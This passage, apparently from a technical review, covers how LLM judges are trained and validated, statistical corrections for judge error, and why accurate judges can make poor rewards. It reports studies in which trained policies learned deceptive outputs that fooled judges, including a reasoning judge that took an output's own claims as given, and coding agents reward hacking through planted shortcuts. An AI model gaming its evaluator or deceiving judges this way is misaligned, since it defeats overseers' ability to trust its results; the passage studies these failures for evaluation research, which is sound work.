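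| Policy | Judge | Lead of the fast judge's policy, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The fast judge was ahead in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for its lead was entirely above zero. Its average lead was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two matches in three. The intervals reflect only the sampling of matches, so a second training run could differ by more than they suggest. Policies trained on reasoned verdicts also fell an average of 130 points after their peak, compared with 60 for those trained on fast verdicts.

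More training on the judge's task didn't always help either. One 4B reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

Judge size made a large difference. With a 4B policy, the average rating of the five best snapshots was 1,467 for a 4B fast judge, 1,513 for 8B and 1,630 for 14B, so ratings kept rising even when the judge was much larger than the policy. The pattern was less regular with reasoning judges, where the average fell from 1,488 at 8B to 1,437 at 14B. Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to all 16 combinations of policy and judge, and found that each doubling of judge size went with 136 more points for fast judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The line describes only these runs, and the next doubling may not bring the same gain, but it suggests that the computing time used for reasoning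 could instead go to running a larger fast judge. However, Liu and colleagues found that a larger fast judge produced only a delay.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two kinds of judge in the creative-writing study differed in training as well as reasoning. The fast judges learned by supervised fine-tuning on the gold verdicts. The reasoning judges learned by GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict and no examples of good reasoning. The gold judge gives fast verdicts, so it produced no reasoning to train them on. Raychev and colleagues tried distilling reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B into a 4B judge, but that judge's accuracy was only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO.

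So their reasoning judges resemble the ones that Liu and colleagues trained without distillation, which also failed. The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Neither gives much reason to expect good rewards from a judge that learned on its own to reason towards the right verdicts.

The choice of gold judge may explain the rest, because in both studies the judges most like the gold judge did best. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasons, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did best. The fast judges did best in the study by Raychev and colleagues, whose gold judge answers at once. Raychev and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that, on unfamiliar stories, their fast judges and the gold judge fall back on preferences they share from before fine-tuning.

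As a further check, a larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared stories from the best policies in two of the settings. It chose the fast judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the fast judge's policy began with the same line. A person who read ten of them would notice the repetition at once, but a judge that sees two stories at a time is unlikely to detect it.

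A fairer test would train both kinds of judge on human labels and have people rate the policies trained with each. The reasoning judges would also need good reasoning to learn from, which is expensive if people have to write it.

### What reasoning can't fix

The case for reasoning before the verdict is strongest when the judge can reach the answer through steps such as adding numbers, tracing a line of code or checking a list of requirements. Reasoning may also make a judge harder to exploit if it learned to reason from a good source, but the evidence comes from one study, in which the best-scoring policies were deceptive.

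A judge that reasons before giving its verdict can still be misled by the text it is judging. Liu and colleagues print the gold judge's reasoning about one of the deceptive outputs. The judge repeats the output's own claims about what the task allowed and takes them as given. It then reasons sensibly enough from those claims, finds nothing adversarial and awards a 9. GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake when it treated claims in an output as part of the user's request.

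Zhou's solving judge avoided this kind of influence by committing to its own answer first, but open-ended requests rarely have an exact answer to match. Under Arena-Hard's prompt for the harder requests, the judge must write its own answer before comparing the other two, yet the deceptive policy still scored 86.2% on those requests. The judge, GPT-4.1, could see both answers while it wrote its own.

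Liu and colleagues propose training judges on deceptive outputs, updating their prompts and rubrics, and combining several judges. But in Zhou's arithmetic experiment, a policy trained against a panel of judges from three model families still learned to get more of its wrong answers accepted by all three.

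## Checking verdicts against known outcomes

The gold judge that Liu and colleagues used gave a 9 to an answer that didn't do what the user asked. A test of a judge can be no better than the labels it uses, so most of the work of validation is getting the labels right.

### Building a test

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 judges could tell whether an AI agent had completed a task on a website, phone or desktop computer. Each judge received the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and the last five screenshots, and returned "success" or "fail".

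Sun and colleagues had to define success before anyone could label a case. They counted an answer as a failure if the agent hadn't obtained or checked it through the computer, even if the answer was correct. They put the same rule in the judges' prompt so that judges and annotators would apply the same standard.

Three annotators then read each record independently. If they all agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, two senior reviewers examined the record together and decided. The work took about 800 hours for 1,019 records, or about 47 minutes each. Annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdict while they work, because it may sway them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form displayed the verdict and that its sample was too small to rule out an effect.

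Careful people can still end up with wrong gold labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that turned contract reviewers' comments into labels and defaulted to "no violation" when certain text was missing. The program marked a contract without the required tax clauses as compliant, so a system that correctly flagged the omission lost points.

The test cases should resemble those the judge will evaluate in use. Sun and colleagues used agents from four model families, and 43% of the runs in their full set succeeded. They also selected 284 hard cases, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. The best judge was right on 89.7% of the full set but 69.7% of the hard set, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a description of the cases.

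Some labelled cases should stay out of sight until the end, while the developer picks a judge, writes its prompt and sets its cutoff on the others. The final measurement also needs an interval. For an accuracy p on n independent cases, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

which is about 2 points for the best judge on the full set and 5 points on the hard set. The next two judges scored 89.5% on the full set, so the test can't tell which of the three is best.

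Cases from the same source tend to succeed or fail together, so the true margin of error is wider than one calculated as if the cases were independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to compare reviewers' comments on 82 scientific papers, and it accounted for this dependence by resampling whole papers when calculating its intervals.

### Measures that allow for guessing

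Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. One judge accepts all 100. Another accepts 64 of the 80 correct answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones.

| Measure | Accepts everything | Accepts 64 correct and 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True-positive rate | 100% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
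| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.11 | 0.48 |

A judge that accepts every output tells good outputs from bad no better than chance, but it can have the same accuracy as a judge that does better than chance. The true-positive rate is the share of good outputs that a judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of bad outputs that the judge rejects.

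AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Because AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, it can hide a practical problem. For example, a judge that gives every wrong answer 0.6 and every correct answer 0.9 has a perfect AUC of 1, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it accepts all the wrong answers too.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

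kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each guessed at its usual rate. The more selective judge accepts 68% of answers, and 80% of all answers are correct according to the gold labels, so chance agreement is 0.68 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.608. Observed agreement is 0.80, which gives a kappa of 0.49.

Krippendorff's alpha, which Liu and colleagues used for scores, makes a similar correction but estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled labels. A judge therefore scores lower if its acceptance rate is higher than that of the gold labels, which is why the judge that accepts everything falls below zero. Alpha can also handle missing labels and more than two raters.

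Accuracy can also mislead on real tests. In *OSReward*, 69.7% of the hard cases are failures, so a program that always answers "fail" would be as accurate as the best judge. Their balanced accuracy differs, at 50% for the program and 69.7% for the judge. Qwen3-VL-30B was right on 69.4% of the full set even though it accepted more than half of the failed runs, and it accepted 98.5% of the failed runs in the hard set. Across all the judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one.

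Average error on a rating scale can be just as misleading. In one of Wahi's systems, an automatic optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing readable ratings, and the scoring program silently entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the prompt with the placeholder, even though a constant rating of 3 has a kappa of zero.

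### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Sun and colleagues reran the judges on the same inputs, with some randomness in how the models chose their words. Between 6% and 9% of the verdicts flipped, but average accuracy stayed about the same.

A judge's accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts flip, because the flips cancel out. If a judge is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and 80 verdicts flip without changing its accuracy, then 40 went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Since only 100 verdicts were wrong to begin with, a wrong verdict was nine times as likely to flip as a right one. A verdict that changes on a rerun therefore deserves suspicion, though many wrong verdicts won't change.

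Reading the probabilities for "success" and "fail" instead of sampling a word removes the noise from sampling, but verdicts are still sensitive to trivial changes in the input. With sampling switched off, changes such as showing three screenshots instead of five flipped 5–7% of verdicts, even though accuracy moved by less than half a point. Someone comparing two agents over a thousand runs can ignore these flips, but they matter more in training, where each verdict becomes the reward for one answer.

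### Judges that agree with each other

Voting to correct individual judges' errors helped only slightly in experiments by Sun and colleagues, where a vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point. By comparison, three judges that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes would reach about 97% by majority vote.

The judges made many of the same mistakes. The top judges agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.71, compared with the 0.60 or so expected if two judges were each right on 89% of the full set and their errors were independent. Sun and colleagues also found that at least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because on a yes-or-no question, one of two judges would almost always be right if one accepted nearly everything and the other rejected nearly everything.

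Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven coding agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on fresh data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each run was reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.87. On the task whose data contained nothing to learn, they still agreed on 86.4% of runs, but kappa was only 0.52. Both judges cleared most of those runs, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance.

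People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Prasad and colleagues set aside six unclear cases, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of the remaining 25. The judges agreed with each other on 23, but the human label differed from their shared verdict on five of those.

Prasad and colleagues chose difficult cases, so 19 out of 25 doesn't estimate the judges' accuracy over all the runs. For difficult cases, the estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 89%. The researchers also compared the verdicts with the drop in each agent's score on fresh data, and the drop was far larger in the runs that the judges had called reward hacking. But the judges had seen those scores before deciding, so this only confirms that they used the evidence.

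### Tuning on the cases that measure success

Another of Wahi's judges rated code repositories from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 repositories, it gave the exact reference score on 12 of them (80%). With the same prompt, it did so on 28 of all 54 repositories (51.9%). If its scores on the 15 tuning repositories stayed the same, it matched the reference on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

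Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which probably explains most of it. But senior engineers scored the 15 repositories, while a model tuned to imitate the engineers labeled the other 39, and the judge may agree less with that model than it would with the engineers. The figure of 12 out of 15 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 93%.

Picking the best-scoring of several versions tends to overstate its accuracy, even if all the versions are equally accurate. If ten judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the best score among them on a 50-case test will average about 88%. Wahi compared six versions of the code judge's prompt on all 54 repositories. The first five matched the reference on 23 to 25 repositories, and the sixth, which had the judge write its rationale before the score, matched on 28. Wahi calls this the only change that worked,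 but the gain over the original prompt was three repositories, measured on the same repositories used to pick the best version.

Held-back cases are a reliable test of generalisation only if there are enough of them. In Wahi's largest suite, optimizing an agent's prompt raised its pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-back ones. Wahi takes the held-back gain as evidence of real generalisation, although it amounts to two cases.

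### Scores that contradict choices

Testers can detect some errors without gold labels. They can have a judge score two answers separately and then choose the better one. If the judge scores one answer higher but chooses the other, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' scores with their choices on 10,800 pairs of answers, using models that were current in 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scores and choices conflicted in 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. These figures include pairs where the scores tied but the choice didn't, or the reverse, so many of the conflicts may come from the coarse scale rather than from opposite verdicts. Using the expected score on a 100-point scale lowered the rates to 14.9% and 22.6%.

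They also looked for inconsistent preferences, such as a judge preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. Of GPT-4o's groups of five answers, 24.3% contained at least one such inconsistency. Each group has ten sets of three, so the rate per set is much lower. Most of the inconsistencies involved ties, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. That pattern isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences too small for a judge to notice can add up to one it can notice.

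Adding up the judge's probabilities over both orders of presentation cut GPT-4o's rate of contradictions from 24.3% to 6.0%. Agreement with the gold choices rose much less, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama. A judge can be consistent and still make errors, for example if it chooses answers only by length.

### When people disagree

An agent either completed its task or didn't, so it made sense for Sun and colleagues to have senior reviewers settle disagreements. On other questions, such as whether a reply is rude, people may still disagree after reading everything carefully.

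Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label 135 examples. The judge's kappa with the combined expert label was 0.77 on whether a model had merely recalled a known law, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. This comparison favours the judge somewhat, because a label combined from five people is less noisy than any one expert's. The judge's agreement with individual experts is a fairer measure, and it ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across the benchmark.

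*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that some items have more than one correct rating, and that the way researchers ask for ratings can distort the validation of a judge model. A rater who finds two labels acceptable but has to choose one will choose more or less arbitrarily. The judge is then marked wrong whenever it picks the other label.

The alternative is to treat the whole spread of human labels as the outcome. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, train judges to match the share of annotators who gave each label. Suppose five people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Three say that it follows, two say that it neither follows nor contradicts, and nobody says that it contradicts. The target is (0.6, 0.4, 0). A measure called the KL divergence compares it with the judge's probabilities q:

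D = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

A judge that assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a divergence of 1.18, and one that assigns 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.05. Both pick the majority label, so they get the same accuracy score, but only the second judge's probabilities reflect the disagreement among people.

Five labels give a rough picture of what people think. If 60% of people would say "follows", in about one in six groups of five, either everyone will say it or at most one person will. Chen and colleagues therefore train against both the observed shares and slightly altered versions of them, and add a term that rewards the majority label. They report that the resulting model matches the human labels more closely and is more accurate than one trained on the majority label alone.

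### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Developers often want an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. They may have judge verdicts on thousands of answers and human labels on a hundred. The judge's pass rate p is usually a biased estimate of the true accuracy a, because, as in Zhou's arithmetic experiment, it includes accepted wrong answers and leaves out rejected correct ones. If t is the judge's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate, solving the earlier pass-rate formula for a gives

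a = (p − f) / (t − f)

The selective judge in the table passes 68% of answers, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 0.48/0.6 = 80%, which is correct. This formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, dates from 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judges, along with an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in t and f.

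The denominator, t − f, is called Youden's J. It is 0.6 for the selective judge and 0 for the judge that accepts everything, so no formula can correct the second judge's verdicts. A small J magnifies every error in the other quantities. Having too few labels also makes the estimates unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one of the two error rates for one catalogue from three labelled cases, so the estimate could only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. Three of the paper's four corrected rates were below zero.

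The formula also assumes that t and f are the same for labelled and unlabelled cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied rates from 164 labelled pairs of comments to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set had no pairs of two human comments, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the assumption failed badly. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3. A developer who measures error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another's can get the comparison backwards and still have an interval that looks conclusive.

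In a made-up case, model A is right 60% of the time and model B 65%. The judge has t = 0.70 and f = 0.30 on A's answers but is a little stricter with B, with t = 0.65 and f = 0.25. It passes 54% of A's answers and 51% of B's. Correcting both with A's rates gives 60% for A and 52.5% for B. This puts B 7.5 points behind when it is really 5 points ahead, a larger error than in the raw pass rates, which put B 3 points behind. J is 0.4 for both models, so comparing the two values wouldn't reveal the problem. Fiedler therefore treats similar values of J as necessary for sharing the rates, but not sufficient.

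Prediction-powered inference is usually more stable. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for how the labelled sample differs from the rest:

estimate = human average + λ · (judge's average on all cases − judge's average on the labelled cases)

Suppose people find 74 of 100 sampled answers correct. The judge passes 82% of the same sample and 85% of the full collection, so the sample was probably a little harder than average. With λ = 1, the estimate adds the full 3-point difference to the human result, giving 74 + 3 = 77%. If the judge is poor, λ should be close to 0, which keeps the estimate close to the 74% from the human labels. The labelled answers must be a random sample of the collection, and comparing two models generally requires human labels for each.

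Judge verdicts only modestly reduce the number of human labels needed. With a very large number of verdicts and the best choice of λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels. For the selective judge, ρ² is about 0.26, so 100 human labels combined with the verdicts give the same precision as about 136 human labels alone. Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the method is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4, that a judge with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use, and that the correction should not be attempted with fewer than 15 human labels.

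Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the new model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller. For rankings based on people's preferences, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that even a very accurate judge can't reproduce each person's choice, so the developer has to keep collecting people's preferences.

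Skipping the correction is risky even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated studies that ran significance tests directly on judges' scores, and found that for many agreement measures the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One plausible reason is that noise hides a judge's bias, so a small bias in a more precise judge is easier to mistake for a real effect. If one of two writing tools leads people to write longer essays and the judge scores longer essays slightly higher, a large enough study will find that tool significantly better.

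All these methods correct averages. A developer who knows that the true accuracy is 80% and not 68% still doesn't know which of the 32 rejected answers were correct. This matters in training because a policy receives its reward one answer at a time.

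## Why an accurate judge can be a poor reward

Selection and training use a judge's scores only to compare answers to the same prompt. A judge can agree well with the gold labels overall and still be bad at this comparison.

### Easy prompts and good answers

Suppose two answers to an easy question have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge that gives 0.85 to both easy answers and 0.25 to both hard ones has a correlation of 0.99 with true quality. But it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question, because it scores them equally, and for the same reason it would give a policy no training signal under GRPO.

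Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, three of them from the same 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores in the dataset. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers, which a developer might well accept, but 0.27 for differences between answers to the same prompt.

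To find out what this costs in practice, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain the judge's choices achieved:

recovery = (chosen answer − random answer) / (best answer − random answer)

where each term is an average reference score. Recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

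Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so it gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs it should have separated.

On 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer that was easy to spot. But comparing all six pairs to find the best of four answers worked less well than scoring each answer separately. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% of the possible gain with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% and 79.8%, respectively. Both samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from the 21.0% in the main test that the two figures probably aren't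 comparable.

Including some terrible answers in a test set makes a judge look much better. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer for each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at choosing among the four ordinary answers.

### The cost of even noise

A simple model shows how much a judge's errors should matter. Suppose its score s is the true quality q plus noise z,

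s = q + z

where q and z are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer that scores 2 may be very good, or it may be ordinary and lucky. Its expected quality is

E[q | s] = s · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(z))

which gives 2 · 1/2 = 1. Half of any high score is luck, on average.

This judge picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. To see why, plot the difference in quality between the two answers on one axis and the difference in noise on the other. Both differences have the same variance, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The judge is wrong only when the noise points the opposite way from the quality and is larger. That happens in two wedges of 45 degrees each, or a quarter of the circle. For a correlation ρ between score and quality, the general formula is

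pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Here ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and its arcsine is π/4, so the accuracy is 1/2 + 1/4.

In best-of-N selection, a judge with this kind of noise achieves a share ρ of the gain that a perfect judge would. Recovery should therefore be close to the correlation within prompts. Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts, and they fit this prediction to within six percentage points:

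| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The fit was poor in a pilot where all four answers came from the same model, as they usually do in practice. The correlation within prompts was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%, but the pilot had only 24 prompts.

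### Rare errors at the top of the scores

Noise spread evenly across answers reduces but does not eliminate the gain from sampling more answers. Other kinds of error can be far worse at the same accuracy.

Another judge might have slightly less noise, with a variance of 0.94 instead of 1, but a serious flaw: it gives a score of 10 to 1% of answers, whatever their quality, perhaps because they contain a phrase that its training labels happened to favour. Its pairwise accuracy is also 75%. Only about 2% of random pairs include an answer with the phrase, and the judge gets half of those right by chance.

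The table shows the average quality of the answer each judge selects, in standard deviations above a random answer.

| Answers sampled | Perfect judge | Even noise | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With four answers, the flaw hardly matters. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, in which case the judge picks it. With 1,000, this is almost certain, so the selected answer is no better than a random one.

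An ordinary test would probably miss this flaw. In 1,000 random pairs, the judge would make about 250 errors, and only about 10 of them would involve the phrase. The flaw causes harm among the highest-scoring answers, which selection picks but a random test mostly leaves out. A policy in training can also learn to write the phrase.

### Tests on trained policies

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tests how well accuracy predicts results with real judges. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each model served as the gold judge while the other nine supplied the reward, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the researchers measured how much the policy's gold score improved, as a share of the improvement from optimizing for the gold judge directly.

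The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was 0.75 for best-of-N with 1,280 answers and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement-learning method than GRPO. More accurate reward models tended to improve the policy more, but reward models of similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

The connection also depended on which pairs were used to measure accuracy. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-N when the pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one, and for PPO when they compared a very good answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so the judge's accuracy among good answers matters more. Errors like the flaw above would also show up among good answers.

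Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Calibration, or how closely a reward model's implied probabilities matched its actual accuracy, barely predicted the results, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

Wen and colleagues also used the even-noise model to predict how much a policy's true score should lag behind its judge's score at each level of accuracy. Some combinations of reward model and gold judge departed clearly from the prediction. Gold scores barely fell under one gold judge, however strong the selection, but fell for nearly every reward model under another. Evenly distributed noise can't cause a fall, so some of these reward models must have made other kinds of error.

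The experiment is tidy partly because the reward models were so similar. They shared a base model, and one of them served as the gold judge. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the results less well across reward models trained on different amounts of data than across models of different sizes.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the synthetic gold judge with people. They had nine strong reward models each score 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and an answer of random rank the rejected one. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO, the method Zhou used for arithmetic, and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes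 over six days without knowing which model was which.

The best policy was trained with Athene-RM-70B and scored 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original Llama. On the usual Elo scale, that means it would win about 55% of comparisons with the original. Four of the nine reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest in the study, produced policies that scored slightly below the original. Those differences were within the margin of error.

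Simple accuracy on pairs that people had already judged predicted these scores best. A reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots against one another was almost unrelated to the scores. Results on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with them, so picking that benchmark's leader would have been worse than picking at random among these nine reward models.

Frick and colleagues got their best prediction, a correlation of 0.80, from a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories rather than its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its judge is weak. The idea is plausible, but a policy trained with DPO on a fixed set of pairs has little chance to find such areas, and nine reward models is a very small sample. With nine cases, their headline correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Comparing many measures on the same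 nine policies also inflates the highest correlation.

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with many more reward models, 113 in all. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results on seven tests, including maths, code and factual questions. The correlation was high partly because these models ranged from poor to very good, whereas Frick and colleagues chose only strong ones, which are much harder to rank.

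For reinforcement learning, the benchmark could identify weak reward models but not rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The policy's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model.

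However, some of the reward models with top benchmark scores barely helped the policy. They had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the policy had started from Tulu. Both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training, so "the same lineage" has to mean more than a shared base model. The policy also did worse, though by a smaller margin, when a reward model had trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run. The same reward models still worked well for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

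### Scores that are too close together

Accuracy depends only on the order of a judge's scores, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with too little variance in its scores makes learning slow even if it ranks every answer correctly.

The simplest case has two possible answers, A and B. If the policy gives A with probability p, a basic policy-gradient step changes the log-odds of A in proportion to

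p(1 − p) · (r_A − r_B)

Suppose p is 0.5 and A is better. A judge that scores A at 1 and B at 0 gives a step of 0.25. A judge that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 gives a step of 0.0025. Both judges are always right, but at the same learning rate the policy initially learns 100 times more slowly from the second. A less accurate judge with wider gaps between its scores could therefore produce a better policy in a limited number of steps.

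The variance also depends on the policy. If the policy writes A only once in a thousand answers, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, and almost every score it receives is the same. So the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly. This may partly explain why lineage mattered for PPO but not for best-of-N, where the size of the gap between two scores makes no difference.

GRPO avoids some of this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. With one A and one B in the group, both judges would give advantages of +1 and −1. But the division also enlarges meaningless differences. If eight equally good answers get scores that differ only in the third decimal place, GRPO still reinforces some and discourages others as strongly as if the differences were large.

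### Overoptimisation curves

Experiments have found a pattern similar to the one in the table of sampled answers above. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed gold reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its labels. They then optimized policies for these trained reward models and found overoptimization: the gold score rose at first, then levelled off or fell while the trained reward model's score kept rising.

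To compare methods, they needed a measure of how far a policy had moved from its starting point. They used the square root of the KL divergence K of the new policy from the starting one, d = √K. For best-of-N,

K = log N − (N − 1)/N

so choosing from 16 answers gives a distance of about 1.35, and choosing from 1,000 gives about 2.43. The gold score then followed two simple curves, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

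R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. α describes how quickly the score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Each method has its own α and β. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. The gain would return to zero at d = 4, but getting there by sampling would take about 24 million answers.

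The made-up judges behave similarly. For the judge with even noise, the gain is between 0.91 and 0.94 times d in every row of the table, so it is close to a straight line with β = 0. For the judge with rare large errors, the gain rises and then collapses. Both judges have the same pairwise accuracy, so accuracy doesn't determine β.

More preference data should delay the fall, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the height of the peak. They model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy moves at most K from its starting point and the judge learned from M comparisons, the gain in true quality can't exceed

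σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

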